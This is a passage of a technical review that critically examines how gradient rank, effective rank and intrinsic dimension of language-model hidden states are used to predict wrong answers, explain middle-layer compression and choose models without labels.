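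To test whether effective rank is useful for choosing data, an experimenter would need to fine-tune copies of the same model on different training sets and compare the results on new problems. The sets would have the same total number of tokens but be selected by effective rank, by response length, by average loss or at random. Length needs attention here too, because *LearnAlign* (2025) found that selecting data by uncorrected gradients in reinforcement learning favoured short responses and produced worse models.

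## Predicting wrong answers from the rank of the gradient

GRADE, which Wang and colleagues presented in April 2026, is the most direct attempt to detect missing knowledge from the rank of a gradient. It predicts whether a model can answer a given question. With Llama 3.1 8B, it reached an AUROC of 0.888 on questions that people had typed into Google and 0.962 on competition mathematics. These scores may well be reliable, but the method's algebra doesn't support Wang and colleagues' explanation for them, which is that the gradient shows how much the model would have to learn relative to the knowledge the question has already activated.

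### Two losses that do not need the right answer

A detector is useful only if it works before anyone knows the right answer, so the loss can't depend on that answer. Wang and colleagues try two losses that don't require it.

The first is the entropy of the model's prediction for the token that follows the question. Computing it doesn't require the model to write an answer. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the entropy is about 0.33. If it gives each 0.5, the entropy is about 0.69.

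The second loss is the usual negative log probability of the tokens in the model's own answer, as if that answer were correct. For long solutions, the method splits the text into steps at punctuation marks, computes a gradient for each step, and averages the resulting measure over the steps.

Neither loss is computed from the correct answer. Lowering the first makes the model more confident in whatever it already favours, and lowering the second makes it more likely to repeat its answer, right or wrong. So it is misleading to describe either gradient as the update that would fill a gap in the model's knowledge.

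### From a gradient to one number per layer

In each layer, Wang and colleagues take the gradient of the last weight matrix in the MLP block, because earlier research suggests that these blocks store much of a model's factual knowledge. For a text of n tokens, let h be the matrix whose rows are the n inputs to this weight matrix, and let Δ be the matrix whose rows are the n error signals. The gradient is then

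g = Δᵀh.

Each row of g is a weighted sum of the rows of h. The method recovers the weights by computing

A = g hᵀ(hhᵀ)†,

where † marks the pseudoinverse, which equals the ordinary inverse whenever one exists. It then forms two n × n matrices, C_g = AᵀA for the gradient and C_h = hhᵀ for the hidden states, and divides the stable rank of the first by the stable rank of the second.

Wang and colleagues give two reasons for using this ratio. They interpret the numerator as the number of directions that need updating and the denominator as the number that the question activates, so the ratio would be the proportion of activated directions that need updating. They also expect longer questions to raise both numbers, which would make the ratio less dependent on length.

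Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so each question yields 32 ratios. A small neural network, the probe, takes these ratios as input and outputs a score for whether the model can answer the question. The probe is trained on questions for which the model's success or failure is already known.

### How well GRADE predicts failure

The tests covered Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B on six datasets. Most questions in Natural Questions (real Google searches) and TriviaQA need a single fact, while HotpotQA questions require the model to combine facts. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The other two are GSM8K and MATH.

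To label the questions, Wang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each factual or multiple-choice question and five solutions to each mathematics problem. They called a question answerable if at least 80% of the samples were right and unanswerable if at most 20% were, with looser cutoffs of 60% and 40% for GSM8K. They dropped the questions in between, which left 77–92% of each dataset. This gives cleaner labels but makes the task easier than in practice, where a detector also has to handle questions the model gets right about half the time.

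The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B. The hidden-state probe is Align-P, which Wang and colleagues trained on the model's hidden states from before it answers. Answer entropy is the entropy of the model's token predictions, summed over its answer.

| Dataset | GRADE, entropy loss | GRADE, own answer | Hidden-state probe | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.888 | 0.841 | 0.793 | 0.643 |
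| TriviaQA | 0.895 | 0.774 | 0.855 | 0.691 |
| HotpotQA | 0.810 | 0.857 | 0.806 | 0.607 |
| MMLU | 0.751 | 0.778 | 0.506 | 0.728 |
| GSM8K | 0.767 | 0.893 | 0.766 | 0.496 |
| MATH | 0.841 | 0.962 | 0.607 | 0.704 |

The entropy version did best on single facts, and the own-answer version did best where the model had to reason. Counting accuracy and AUROC for all three models gives 36 comparisons. The own-answer version came first in 19 of them, the entropy version in 14 and Align-P in 3. (The paper's text credits the 19 to the entropy version, but its table shows otherwise.)

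Some of the methods compared with GRADE were weak. On MMLU, Align-P had an AUROC near chance but an accuracy of 75.9%. A classifier gets this combination if it almost always predicts the more common class, so about three-quarters of the questions probably belonged to one class. GRADE's accuracy on the same questions was 70–73%, no better than always predicting that class.

A stronger baseline, which needs no training, checks whether several sampled answers agree. It reached 0.825 on HotpotQA, slightly above the entropy version of GRADE, and 0.830 on Natural Questions. Wang and colleagues did not report a baseline that uses the size of the gradient, which would have shown whether the gradient's rank adds anything beyond its size.

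GRADE mostly kept its advantage over Align-P when the form of the questions changed between training and testing. Wang and colleagues trained each probe on long inputs and tested it on short ones, and vice versa. They did the same with questions that came with a retrieved document and questions that didn't. GRADE had the higher AUROC in 10 of 12 comparisons, and both exceptions were on TriviaQA. The largest gap was on HotpotQA, where GRADE scored 0.842 and Align-P scored 0.673 when trained without documents and tested with them.

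These transfer tests make it unlikely that the probe relies on a fixed length cutoff. They don't rule out length altogether, because inputs also vary in length within the long and short groups.

When another model paraphrased the questions, GRADE's accuracy changed by less than 10% on every dataset. It generalized less well from one dataset to another. The own-answer version transferred best, while the entropy version lost a good deal of accuracy even between Natural Questions and TriviaQA, whose questions cover similar kinds of facts.

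### Answers that are consistently wrong

Methods that rely on disagreement between sampled answers fail when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. Wang and colleagues collected 500 such questions and counted how often each detector classified them as unanswerable. GRADE did so for 72.6%, Align-P for 67.5% and answer entropy for 32.8%. The agreement check classified none as unanswerable because the sampled answers were identical.

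These percentages can't be interpreted without a false-alarm rate. All 500 answers were wrong, so a detector that called every question unanswerable would have scored 100%. GRADE's lead over Align-P is about 25 questions, which could come from a slightly greater tendency to call any question unanswerable. Adding 500 questions that the model consistently answers correctly and computing the AUROC between the two groups would fix this.

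### What remains after the projection

Wang and colleagues describe the step from g to C_g as projecting the gradient onto the space spanned by the hidden states. The gradient already lies in that space, so projecting it changes nothing, but rewriting it in terms of the hidden states changes a great deal.

If the rows of h are linearly independent, hhᵀ has an ordinary inverse. Substituting g = Δᵀh into the formula for A gives

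A = Δᵀ(hhᵀ)(hhᵀ)⁻¹ = Δᵀ

and therefore

C_g = AᵀA = ΔΔᵀ.

The hidden states cancel, leaving the Gram matrix of the error signals. Its entry in row s and column t is the dot product of the error signals for tokens s and t.

The rows of h should be linearly independent for almost any ordinary question, because there are only a few dozen tokens and each row has thousands of dimensions. Katz and colleagues found that, outside the last layer, the rank of an MLP gradient almost always equalled the number of tokens, which would be impossible if the inputs were linearly dependent. When some rows of h are dependent, C_g becomes ΠΔΔᵀΠ, where Π projects onto the column space of h.

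The rank ratio is thus the stable rank of the error signals divided by the stable rank of the hidden states. It can exceed one, so it is not a proportion. Suppose a text has two tokens whose hidden states are nearly parallel, so that their stable rank is about 1, while their error signals are equally long and perpendicular, so that C_g has a stable rank of 2. The ratio is then about 2. Read as a proportion, this would mean that the update takes up about 200% of the activated space.

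A token's error signal measures how the loss would change if the MLP block's output at that token changed. With the entropy loss, the stable rank of these signals is roughly the number of independent ways the question's tokens affect the model's certainty about its next token. It is 1 if only one token matters and 10 if ten tokens matter equally and their signals are perpendicular.

This count could still be related to knowledge. A model that recognises the subject of a question may draw mainly on the few tokens that name it, while a model that doesn't may draw weakly on many tokens. But the count would then reflect how information moves through the model, not how much information is missing. Stable rank also ignores the size of the error signals, even though that size depends more directly on how well the model predicts the text.

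In the last layer, the entropy version contains no information from the gradient. As in Katz and colleagues' experiment, the loss covers only the final prediction, so only the final token has an error signal in that layer and ΔΔᵀ has a single nonzero entry. Its rank and stable rank are both 1 whatever the model knows, so the ratio is 1 divided by the stable rank of the hidden states. GRADE was supposed to improve on measures of hidden states because those measures also respond to irrelevant features of the question.

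With the own-answer loss, the rank of the last layer's gradient can be as high as the number of answer tokens in the loss, so answer length affects the measure even when the question is the same.

The algebra also affects Wang and colleagues' coloured maps, which are meant to show where a solution exceeds the model's knowledge. They score each token by the sum of its row in C_g, which is the dot product of that token's error signal with the sum of all the error signals. A high score means the token's signal is large and points the same way as the total. In a correct GSM8K solution, the high scores fell on words such as "multiply" and on the number that followed, while in an incorrect one they spread over most of the text. The maps may help find where the model was unsure, but a confident mistake may not stand out.

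### What the trained probe contributes

At any single layer, answerable and unanswerable questions have nearly the same ratios, and no layer separates them consistently across cases. If a larger required update meant a larger gap in knowledge, the unanswerable questions should have visibly higher ratios. Cutoffs based on the middle layer, the last layer or the average of all layers did clearly worse than the probe.

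The prediction therefore comes from the pattern across layers, which the probe has to learn from labelled examples. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe uses about 50,000 weights to process 32 ratios, so it can learn almost any pattern that separates the groups in the training data. Its success shows that the ratios contain information about correctness, but not that rank rises when knowledge is missing, or even that the relationship has a consistent direction.

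Input length could be part of the pattern, since the ratio still had a correlation of 0.18 with it. That figure is for a single measure, and a network that combines 32 weakly correlated ratios might recover length much more accurately. Training the same network to predict length from the ratios would show whether it can.

Wang and colleagues found that the numerator alone, the gradient's rank, predicted correctness well, though the ratio did better in most cases. They did not test the denominator alone. In the entropy version, the last layer's ratio depends only on the hidden states, so the hidden states' stable rank across all layers is an obvious baseline, and it would not require computing a gradient.

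### Disagreement between sampled answers

Several other methods look for wrong answers using the geometry of the hidden states instead of gradients. The simplest idea is that a model's answers to a question will be much the same each time if it has learned the correct one. *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) samples ten answers to a question and takes the hidden state of each answer's last token in the model's middle layer. It then computes the covariance matrix of these ten vectors, adds 0.001 to each eigenvalue so that none is zero, and averages the logarithms to get a score called EigenScore.

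Suppose the ten vectors all have length 1. If they are identical, one eigenvalue is 10 and the other nine are 0, so the score is (ln 10.001 + 9 ln 0.001)/10, or about −6. If they are all perpendicular to each other, every eigenvalue is 1 and the score is about 0, so a higher score means more disagreement.

On LLaMA 7B, EigenScore's AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.83 across four question-answering datasets. Comparing the words of the answers instead of the hidden states gave 0.76 to 0.84. Using the hidden states improved AUROC by up to about 0.05 on some datasets, but not at all on TriviaQA. Chen and colleagues also clipped extreme values in the model's last layers to catch wrong answers that the model repeats consistently, but this raised AUROC by less than 0.02.

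Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty*, replace the average logarithm with the effective rank of the same kind of matrix. In the example above, the effective rank would be 1 for ten identical vectors and 10 for ten perpendicular ones. They interpret it as the number of different meanings among the answers. Effective rank's average AUROCs for three models were between 0.75 and 0.78, within 0.01 of EigenScore's. Semantic entropy, which uses a second language model to group the answers by meaning, did about equally well. The three methods probably agree because they all measure how much the answers differ.

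The results at different sampling temperatures fit this explanation. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. On Mistral 7B, the best version of the effective-rank method averaged 0.78 at a temperature of 1, but only 0.68 at a temperature of 0.1, where repeated answers barely differ. At the lower temperature, asking the model whether its own answer was false did better than the effective-rank method, scoring 0.70.

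Wang, Wei and colleagues also looked for a signal within a single answer. They computed the effective rank of the hidden states across every three consecutive layers and averaged the results. The average was around 1.9 for nearly every answer and was a weak predictor of which answers were wrong, with an AUROC of about 0.57. Nearly all the useful information came from the differences between answers.

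### The local dimension around an answer

*Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension* (Yin, Srinivasa and Chang, 2024) instead compares an answer's hidden state with those of answers to other questions, and estimates how many dimensions the surrounding hidden states occupy. Doubling the radius around a point takes in about four times as many neighbours in a flat two-dimensional region and about eight times as many in three dimensions, so the dimension can be estimated from how fast the number of neighbours grows.

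If Q₁ to Q_T are the distances to the T nearest neighbours, the basic estimate is

m = 1 / [average of ln(Q_T/Qⱼ) for j = 1 to T − 1].

If a point has three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4, the average log ratio of the largest distance to the other two is 1.04, and the estimated dimension is the inverse of that, about 1. At distances 3, 3.5 and 4, the average is 0.21 and the estimate is about 4.7. Yin and colleagues use 500 neighbours and correct for uneven density.

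They expected wrong answers to have a higher local dimension because they thought true statements resemble ordinary human text, while a wrong answer mixes a human question with text peculiar to the model. On TriviaQA, the estimated dimension averaged 8.7 for true answers and 12.0 for false ones. Across four datasets, the AUROC averaged 0.746 for Llama 2 7B and 0.764 for Llama 2 13B. It dropped only slightly when the neighbours came from a different dataset.

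Another of their results makes the measure harder to interpret. As they trained Llama 2 7B to follow instructions, its accuracy and its average local dimension both tended to rise, and temporary drops in accuracy coincided with drops in dimension. So a higher dimension went with worse answers within one model but with better performance across checkpoints. This means you can't tell much about how much a model knows from an absolute value such as 10.

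### Later tests with different labels

The original studies of all three measures mainly used ROUGE-L to decide which answers were right. ROUGE-L measures how closely an answer matches the words of a reference answer, in the same order. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) points out that a correct but wordy answer can be marked wrong. For example, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813" gets a low score if the reference is just "1813".

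The study kept the same answers and detectors but replaced the ROUGE labels with GPT-4o mini's judgements. EigenScore's average AUROC dropped from 0.763 to 0.686 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.817 to 0.656 for Mistral 7B. The average AUROC of an effective-rank score based on the final layer's hidden states dropped from 0.765 to 0.638 for Llama and from 0.765 to 0.611 for Mistral. This score is not the measure that Wang, Wei and colleagues use.

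The researchers chose 200 answers on which GPT-4o mini and ROUGE disagreed, and human raters agreed with GPT-4o mini much more often. This sample therefore exaggerates how often ROUGE is wrong in general.

Answer length explains much of the drop. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, and answers of more than 100 tokens always failed the ROUGE test. Because the detector and the labels both responded to length, they matched each other more closely than either matched the truth. Wrong answers still tended to be longer under the better labels. When the prompt included five examples, the average length of ten sampled answers gave an AUROC of 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral, while EigenScore gave 0.747 and 0.694.

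Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, tested EigenScore and local intrinsic dimension on the same two models. They labeled an answer correct if it exactly matched the reference answer, and used a language model to judge the rest.

| Measure | Tested by | Models | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | Chen and colleagues | LLaMA 7B and 13B, OPT 6.7B | 0.79–0.81 |
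| EigenScore | *The Illusion of Progress* | Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B | 0.69, 0.66 |
| EigenScore | Wang, Cao and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B | 0.55, 0.71 |
| Local dimension | Yin and colleagues | Llama 2 7B and 13B | 0.75, 0.76 |
| Local dimension | Wang, Cao and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B | 0.53, 0.56 |
| Effective rank of ten answers | Wang, Wei and colleagues | Llama 2 7B and 13B, Mistral 7B | 0.75–0.78 |

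Local dimension was barely better than chance in the later test. The models, datasets and labels all changed, so the cause can't be identified from this comparison. A likely contributor is that Llama 3.1 often kept writing after it had answered, repeating itself or changing the subject until it reached the 30-token limit. The hidden state of the last token then reflected this extra text. Mistral usually stopped after one sentence. Cutting off every answer after its first sentence improved the results of all the methods, and helped Llama more than Mistral.

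The same experiment is some of the best evidence against treating dimension as a sign of truth. In the layers that Wang, Cao and colleagues selected, cutting the answers short hardly changed the intrinsic dimension of the hidden states but made right and wrong answers much easier to separate. Two sets of hidden states can therefore have nearly the same dimension and contain very different amounts of information about correctness.

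Probes trained on the hidden states themselves did far better, averaging 0.725 for Llama and 0.853 for Mistral before any cutting. These probes have an advantage over EigenScore and local dimension because they learn from labelled data. GRADE does too, so probes like these are the right comparison for it. Wang, Cao and colleagues found that dimension could help choose which layer to probe, but choosing the layer with the lowest validation loss gave almost the same results, 0.725 and 0.846.

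### Wrong answers as a label for missing knowledge

These experiments all test whether a measure predicts wrong answers. Interpreting a wrong answer as a knowledge gap also assumes that the model answered wrongly because it lacked the knowledge. GRADE's datasets give several reasons to doubt this assumption.

For factual questions, Wang and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it exactly matched the reference. This is even stricter than ROUGE, which can already be far too strict. When Mistral answered Natural Questions without examples in the prompt, 7.8% of its answers counted as right under ROUGE and 39.0% when GPT-4o mini judged them. For Llama with five examples of short answers, the figures were 28.1% and 29.2%. Exact matching is therefore a bigger problem for GRADE if the models were often wordy, because the probe may then have learned partly to recognise questions that tend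 to get long answers. Relabelling the existing answers with a language-model judge would be an easy way to check.

On MMLU, a model can get the right answer by luck. If it guesses on a group of four-option questions but picks the same option each time a question is repeated, it will be right every time on about a quarter of them, and those questions will get the label "answerable".

When the prompt includes a retrieved document, the document may contain the answer. The model can then answer correctly without having stored the fact, and a wrong answer may only mean that it misread the document.

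GRADE's highest score for Llama was an AUROC of 0.962 on MATH, where missing facts are probably the least common cause of failure. A model can know every theorem a problem requires and still make an algebra mistake. Harder problems also tend to need longer solutions, and the own-answer loss uses the whole solution, so the number of steps or tokens might account for much of the score. Wang and colleagues do not report a baseline that uses only solution length.

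A model can get a question wrong because it never stored the fact or because it stored the fact but can't recall it, and even a perfect record of right and wrong answers would not separate these cases. Calderon and colleagues' procedure could separate them for Llama 3.1 8B, and GRADE could then score only the questions that the model gets wrong. If GRADE distinguished never-stored from stored facts with an AUROC well above 0.5 on questions of matched length, that would be the first direct evidence that it measures knowledge itself.

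Correctness is the right label for warning a user that an answer is probably wrong, whether the model never stored the fact or stored it but can't recall it. The cause matters for deciding what to do next. Someone has to supply a fact the model never stored, through a document or more training, but if the model only has trouble recalling it, letting the model reason before it answers may be enough.

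## Effective rank across the layers of a language model

A detector that reads hidden states works better at some layers than at others, so it would help to have a way to identify the informative ones. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) measured how widely hidden states spread at every layer of several models, and compared this with each layer's usefulness for other tasks. In many models the spread falls sharply in the middle layers, which also tend to be the most useful. Later work traced most of the fall to a single token, so it is weaker evidence than it first seemed that these layers compress text to its essentials.

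### Entropy within a text and across texts

Skean and colleagues compute prompt entropy for one text at a given layer. The hidden states of the text's tokens form the rows of a matrix Z, and the Gram matrix ZZᵀ contains the dot products between those hidden states. Its eigenvalues are the squared singular values of Z. Skean and colleagues divide each eigenvalue by the sum of them all and take the Shannon entropy of the results.

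Dataset entropy uses the same formula as prompt entropy but describes many texts, so each row of the matrix is the average of one text's token vectors. A text that repeats one word has a low prompt entropy, but a thousand such texts, each repeating a different word, could have a high dataset entropy.

Exponentiating either entropy gives the version of effective rank that uses squared singular values. Squaring makes an uneven spectrum more uneven, so this version is never larger than Roy and Vetterli's original. A theorem in *Layer by Layer* reverses this inequality. Its proof assumes that the singular values and their squares both sum to one, which is possible only for a matrix of rank one. The paper's experiments don't depend on the theorem.

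### The fall in the middle layers

On Wikipedia text, the prompt entropy of Pythia-410M drops steeply in the middle layers and then recovers. The drop is deeper in larger Pythia models and deepens during training. BERT, which uses the words on both sides of each position, has high entropy across all its layers. Mamba, which replaces attention with a running state, has a flatter curve than Pythia.

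Skean and colleagues found a similar dip in AIM, an image model that predicts the next patch of a picture. They conclude that training a model to predict what follows causes the dip by leading the model to discard details in its middle layers. But Mamba also learns by predicting the next token, so this can't be the full explanation.

To test how useful each layer is, they used its output as an embedding, a vector that summarises a text, on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB). The tasks include classifying texts, grouping similar texts and judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer performed better than the last one, by 2–16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle.

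Intermediate layers also beat the last one in BERT and Mamba, which have no comparable dip, so this doesn't show that compression makes a layer useful. Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B for embedding also had no consistent effect on prompt entropy. Compared with the original model, it was higher in one fine-tuned version and lower in another, though both became less sensitive to small changes in spelling.

Skean and colleagues also interpret entropy differently from case to case. They describe low entropy in Pythia's middle layers as filtering out noise, but they describe the higher entropy in Qwen2.5-Math, compared with ordinary Qwen2.5, as preserving context for reasoning. Both descriptions may be right, but if so, we can't tell from entropy alone whether a layer is working well.

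The input text has a large effect on entropy. In Pythia-410M, repeating tokens lowered entropy in the middle layers, random tokens raised it in the first few layers, and longer prompts also raised it. A fair comparison would therefore need texts that match in repetition as well as length.

### How one long vector dominates the spectrum

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo et al., 2025) gives a simpler explanation for the dip. Many models place a special marker at the beginning of every text. In an early layer, a few entries of the marker's hidden state become enormous, and the state's length (norm) grows by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. At the same layer, prompt entropy falls and many attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention block, start to direct most of their attention to the marker, which researchers call an attention sink.

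They observed this in six models on 7,500 GSM8K problems, and in single-prompt checks of models with up to 120 billion parameters. It happens at the same layer for every text (layer 5 in Pythia 410M). Layer-to-layer changes in the marker's length had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy.

They also prove that a long enough vector must lower the entropy. Let M be the squared length of the marker's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The largest squared singular value, σ₁², is the greatest total squared length that the rows can have along any single direction. Along the marker's own direction, the total is M plus the share α of R that lies along it. The best direction does at least as well, so

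σ₁² ≥ M + αR.

The squared singular values sum to M + R, so the largest is at least (M + αR)/(M + R) of the total. If M is 99 times R, one direction has at least 99% of the total, however varied the other tokens are.

Suppose a text has a marker and 100 ordinary tokens. The ordinary tokens' vectors all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another and to the marker's vector. Only the length of the marker's vector varies in the table.

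| Length of the marker's vector | Effective rank, original formula | Effective rank, squared version | Either version without the marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 101 | 100 |
| 10 | 89.2 | 20 | 100 |
| 100 | 20 | 1.11 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 2.06 | 1.001 | 100 |

When the marker has a length of 1,000, the squared version makes it look as if the layer has reduced the text to a single dimension, even though the 100 ordinary tokens are as varied as before. Real token vectors overlap, so their effective rank would be well below 100, but a long marker would hide that rank in the same way.

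The recovery near the end of the model has the same cause. In the last layers, the ordinary tokens' vectors grow quickly, and the ratio of the marker's length to theirs falls from more than 1,000 to less than 10. Gemma 7B reaches a similarly high ratio because its vectors all start out long and the middle layers shrink the ordinary ones.

### Removing the long vector

To test the cause, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues deleted the first MLP block's contribution to the marker's vector in Llama 3 8B. That vector then stayed at most twice as long as the other tokens' vectors. The share of attention heads that used the marker as a sink fell from 85–100% to zero, and the entropy stayed at 0.4–0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02.

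The size of this effect depends on the units, which the paper gives as bits in the text but as "normalized entropy" on the plots. If the values are bits, the removal raised the squared version of effective rank only from about 1.01 to 1.4. If they are fractions of the maximum possible entropy, it rose from about 1.1 to 11 in a 200-token text. The second reading better fits the conclusion that the compression disappeared.

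In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, the long vector develops in more than one stage, and the dip disappeared only after the researchers blocked every stage. In some cases the attention sinks remained after the entropy recovered, so the two effects don't always occur together.

Deleting part of an MLP block also changes what every later layer computes. One could instead leave the model unchanged and omit the marker's row when computing the entropy. If the dip vanished, it would be due to that one token rather than to how the model represents the rest of the text.

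Dataset entropy could have the same problem, because the marker's vector is nearly identical in every text. In the example above, where the marker's vector has length 1,000, the marker contributes a vector of length 10 to the average, and all the other tokens together contribute one of length at most 1. Texts with similar numbers of tokens would then have nearly parallel averages, whatever they were about. Excluding the marker from the averages would avoid this.

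Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues think the middle layers do compress information, and that this is why they work well for embedding. They trained simple classifiers on the hidden states, and these performed best at 25–75% of the model's depth. But if the marker accounts for most of the drop in dimension, that drop may have little to do with the classifiers' success. Repeating the embedding tests on the model without the long vector would help to settle this. Evo, a DNA model, shows the same collapse at layer 11, and *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) recommends taking embeddings from layer 10, just before the collapse.

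The model's own predictions improve in much later layers than the classifiers' scores do. When the researchers applied the unembedding matrix to intermediate layers, accuracy on multiple-choice questions hardly changed until about halfway through the model and then rose sharply. Earlier layers may still contain the answer in a form that a separate classifier can find but the unembedding matrix can't use, because training fits that matrix to the last layer.

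### The rise and fall of rank during pre-training

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tracked rank over training in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*. They used the final token of each of 15,000 texts instead of all the tokens of one text. This keeps the opening marker out of the matrix. They subtracted the average vector and computed the squared version of effective rank at the last layer.

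While the loss fell almost steadily in the OLMo-2 and Pythia models studied, the effective rank changed in three phases. It collapsed in the first steps, when the models were producing repetitive text, then grew two- to threefold, and then declined as the variation concentrated in the strongest directions. OLMo-2 7B showed signs of another rise and fall later in training.

They compared these phases with how closely the model follows memorised word sequences. For each token of an answer, a lookup program finds the longest run of preceding tokens that occurs in the training data, and predicts the token from what followed that run. On TriviaQA, 89% of the runs had five tokens or fewer. The rank correlation between the lookup's probabilities and the model's rose while effective rank was growing, peaked near the end of the growth, and then levelled off or fell slightly.

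Most of the improvement on TriviaQA came later, while effective rank was falling. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved in both phases. Li, Agrawal and colleagues suggest that models first learn short phrases, which takes many directions, and then patterns over longer stretches of text, which let the representation become more compact. They describe their findings as mainly correlational.

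The models' recall of facts on TriviaQA improved most while their rank was declining, which is evidence against treating a higher rank as a sign of more knowledge. The same rank also occurred at least twice in training, once while the rank was rising and once while it was falling, with very different scores.

Li, Agrawal and colleagues reproduced the phases in a much simpler network, a linear model trained to sort inputs into classes. Its effective rank first grew and then shrank when some classes were much more common than others and the model had fewer dimensions than classes. If either condition was missing, the effective rank did not decline. Language models meet both conditions, because a few tokens are extremely common and the vocabulary is much larger than the width of the hidden states. The decline in their effective rank may therefore depend more on token frequencies and model width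 than on which facts the model has learned.

Their most informative test removed directions from the hidden states of trained models and measured accuracy on SciQ, where guessing gives 25%.

| Model | All directions | Without the strongest 10 | Only the strongest 10 | Only the strongest 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 83.8% | 84.9% | 22.5% | 31.8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.6% | 89.3% | 20.2% | 32.7% |
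| OLMo-2-7B | 97.0% | 96.6% | 15.5% | 30.8% |

The models still worked without the ten strongest directions but not without the many weaker ones. These strong directions greatly affect effective rank, and deleting them would probably raise it considerably. Effective rank can therefore change a great deal while the model's ability to answer questions hardly changes. Song and colleagues found something similar in gradients, where the directions that made up most of the gradient's length contributed little to learning.

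After pre-training, the effective rank in a version of Llama 3.1 8B rose during supervised fine-tuning and training on human preferences, and fell during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The reinforcement learning raised the share of competition problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts, but lowered the share it solved at least once in 256. The lower rank accompanied less varied solutions, which does not necessarily mean that the model knew less mathematics.

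### Dimension and the predictability of text

In an earlier study, *Bridging Information-Theoretic and Geometric Compression in Language Models*, Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni (2023) linked the dimension of hidden states to how well a model predicts text. They ran three sizes of OPT, an open model from Meta, on collections of text ranging from tweets to computer code. At every layer, they took the hidden state of each passage's last token and estimated the dimension of the resulting set of vectors, mostly with methods based on the distances between neighbours.

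The highest dimension in any layer was usually below 100, though the vectors had 1,024 to 4,096 entries. Collections that the model predicted better had lower dimensions. In the largest model (6.7 billion parameters), dimension had a rank correlation of 0.51 with perplexity. Its correlation with the average perplexity during later fine-tuning was 0.72, so low-dimensional text also seemed easier to learn. Some of this second correlation is expected, since text that is easy to predict before fine-tuning usually remains so.

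Dimension also correlated with the number of different tokens in a collection (0.50), but collections with larger vocabularies did not have higher perplexity. A collection can therefore have a high dimension because it uses many different words, not because it is hard for the model to predict.

How well dimension predicts perplexity and ease of learning also depends on the estimator. Principal component analysis, which counts straight directions as effective rank does, was among the worst predictors. The neighbour-based methods, which can follow curved surfaces, were the best. The 2023 results therefore support local dimension more strongly than effective rank.

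Later work with such estimates found that dimension peaks in the middle layers, where prompt entropy dips. According to *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024), the peak is much smaller for random text and absent in untrained models. It falls roughly at the boundary between layers that do poorly on tests of grammar and meaning and layers that do fairly well. *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (2024) found a correlation of 0.85 between a layer's dimension and how well its hidden states predicted people's brain activity in fMRI scans.

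The peak and the dip need not conflict. Dimension across many texts depends on how the texts differ from one another, while prompt entropy depends on how the tokens within one text differ and is very sensitive to a single long vector. A layer's hidden states could vary across texts even if its prompt entropy is near zero.

The peak is better evidence of learned structure than the dip because it has been compared with controls such as random text and untrained models, which are mostly missing for the dip. It still describes how a layer processes language in general, not the layer's knowledge of any subject.

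### Choosing a model without labelled data

Effective rank has a more practical use in choosing between models. In 2023 Garrido and colleagues proposed RankMe, which uses only unlabelled inputs to measure the effective rank of a network's representations and estimate how well they will work on later tasks. Skean and colleagues note that scores of this kind often correlate strongly with accuracy in computer vision. The idea is plausible because a classifier has difficulty telling inputs apart when the network gives them all nearly the same vector.

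*Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (Jiang, Yang and Tam, 2026) measures how much a model's main directions change between its first and last layers, a quantity related to effective rank. The paper tests this measure on 25 text-embedding models and 30 MTEB tasks. For each model and task, r is the smallest number of directions that accounts for 95% of the variance in the last layer. The r strongest directions at each of the two layers define a subspace, and the paper measures the r principal angles between the two subspaces. The score is the square root of the sum of the squared angles.

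Across the 25 models, the score had an average rank correlation of 0.64 with performance. The correlation was positive on all 30 tasks and statistically significant on 28. It averaged 0.67 for classification and 0.68 for retrieval, in which the model finds documents relevant to a query. On six ordinary language models, the score's correlation with MMLU exam results was also 0.64, but six models are too few for a firm conclusion.

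These correlations are strong enough to help narrow a list of candidates when no labelled data exist. It is less clear whether they reflect movement between layers, because the score also grows with r. If all the angles are 90 degrees, the score is about 1.57 times √r, which is 15.7 for 100 directions and 31.4 for 400. So a model could score well simply because its last layer spreads over many directions, which is close to what RankMe measures.

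Jiang and colleagues did not compare their score with RankMe or other label-free methods. Ranking the same 25 models by r alone would show how much the angles add. Parameter count would be another useful baseline, since larger models may do better for many reasons and these models range from a six-layer network to one built on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma.

The same team used its measurements to decide which layers to delete, with mixed results. One rule removed the layers where the main directions moved and turned least. Deleting 5% of the eligible layers this way reduced average performance by 2.1%, compared with 4.8% for random deletion. Deleting 20% reduced it by 21.3%, compared with 12.1% for random deletion. A layer that hardly changes the main directions can still be necessary for performance, perhaps because of its effect on the weaker directions that mattered in the SciQ test.

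### Low rank in the last layers

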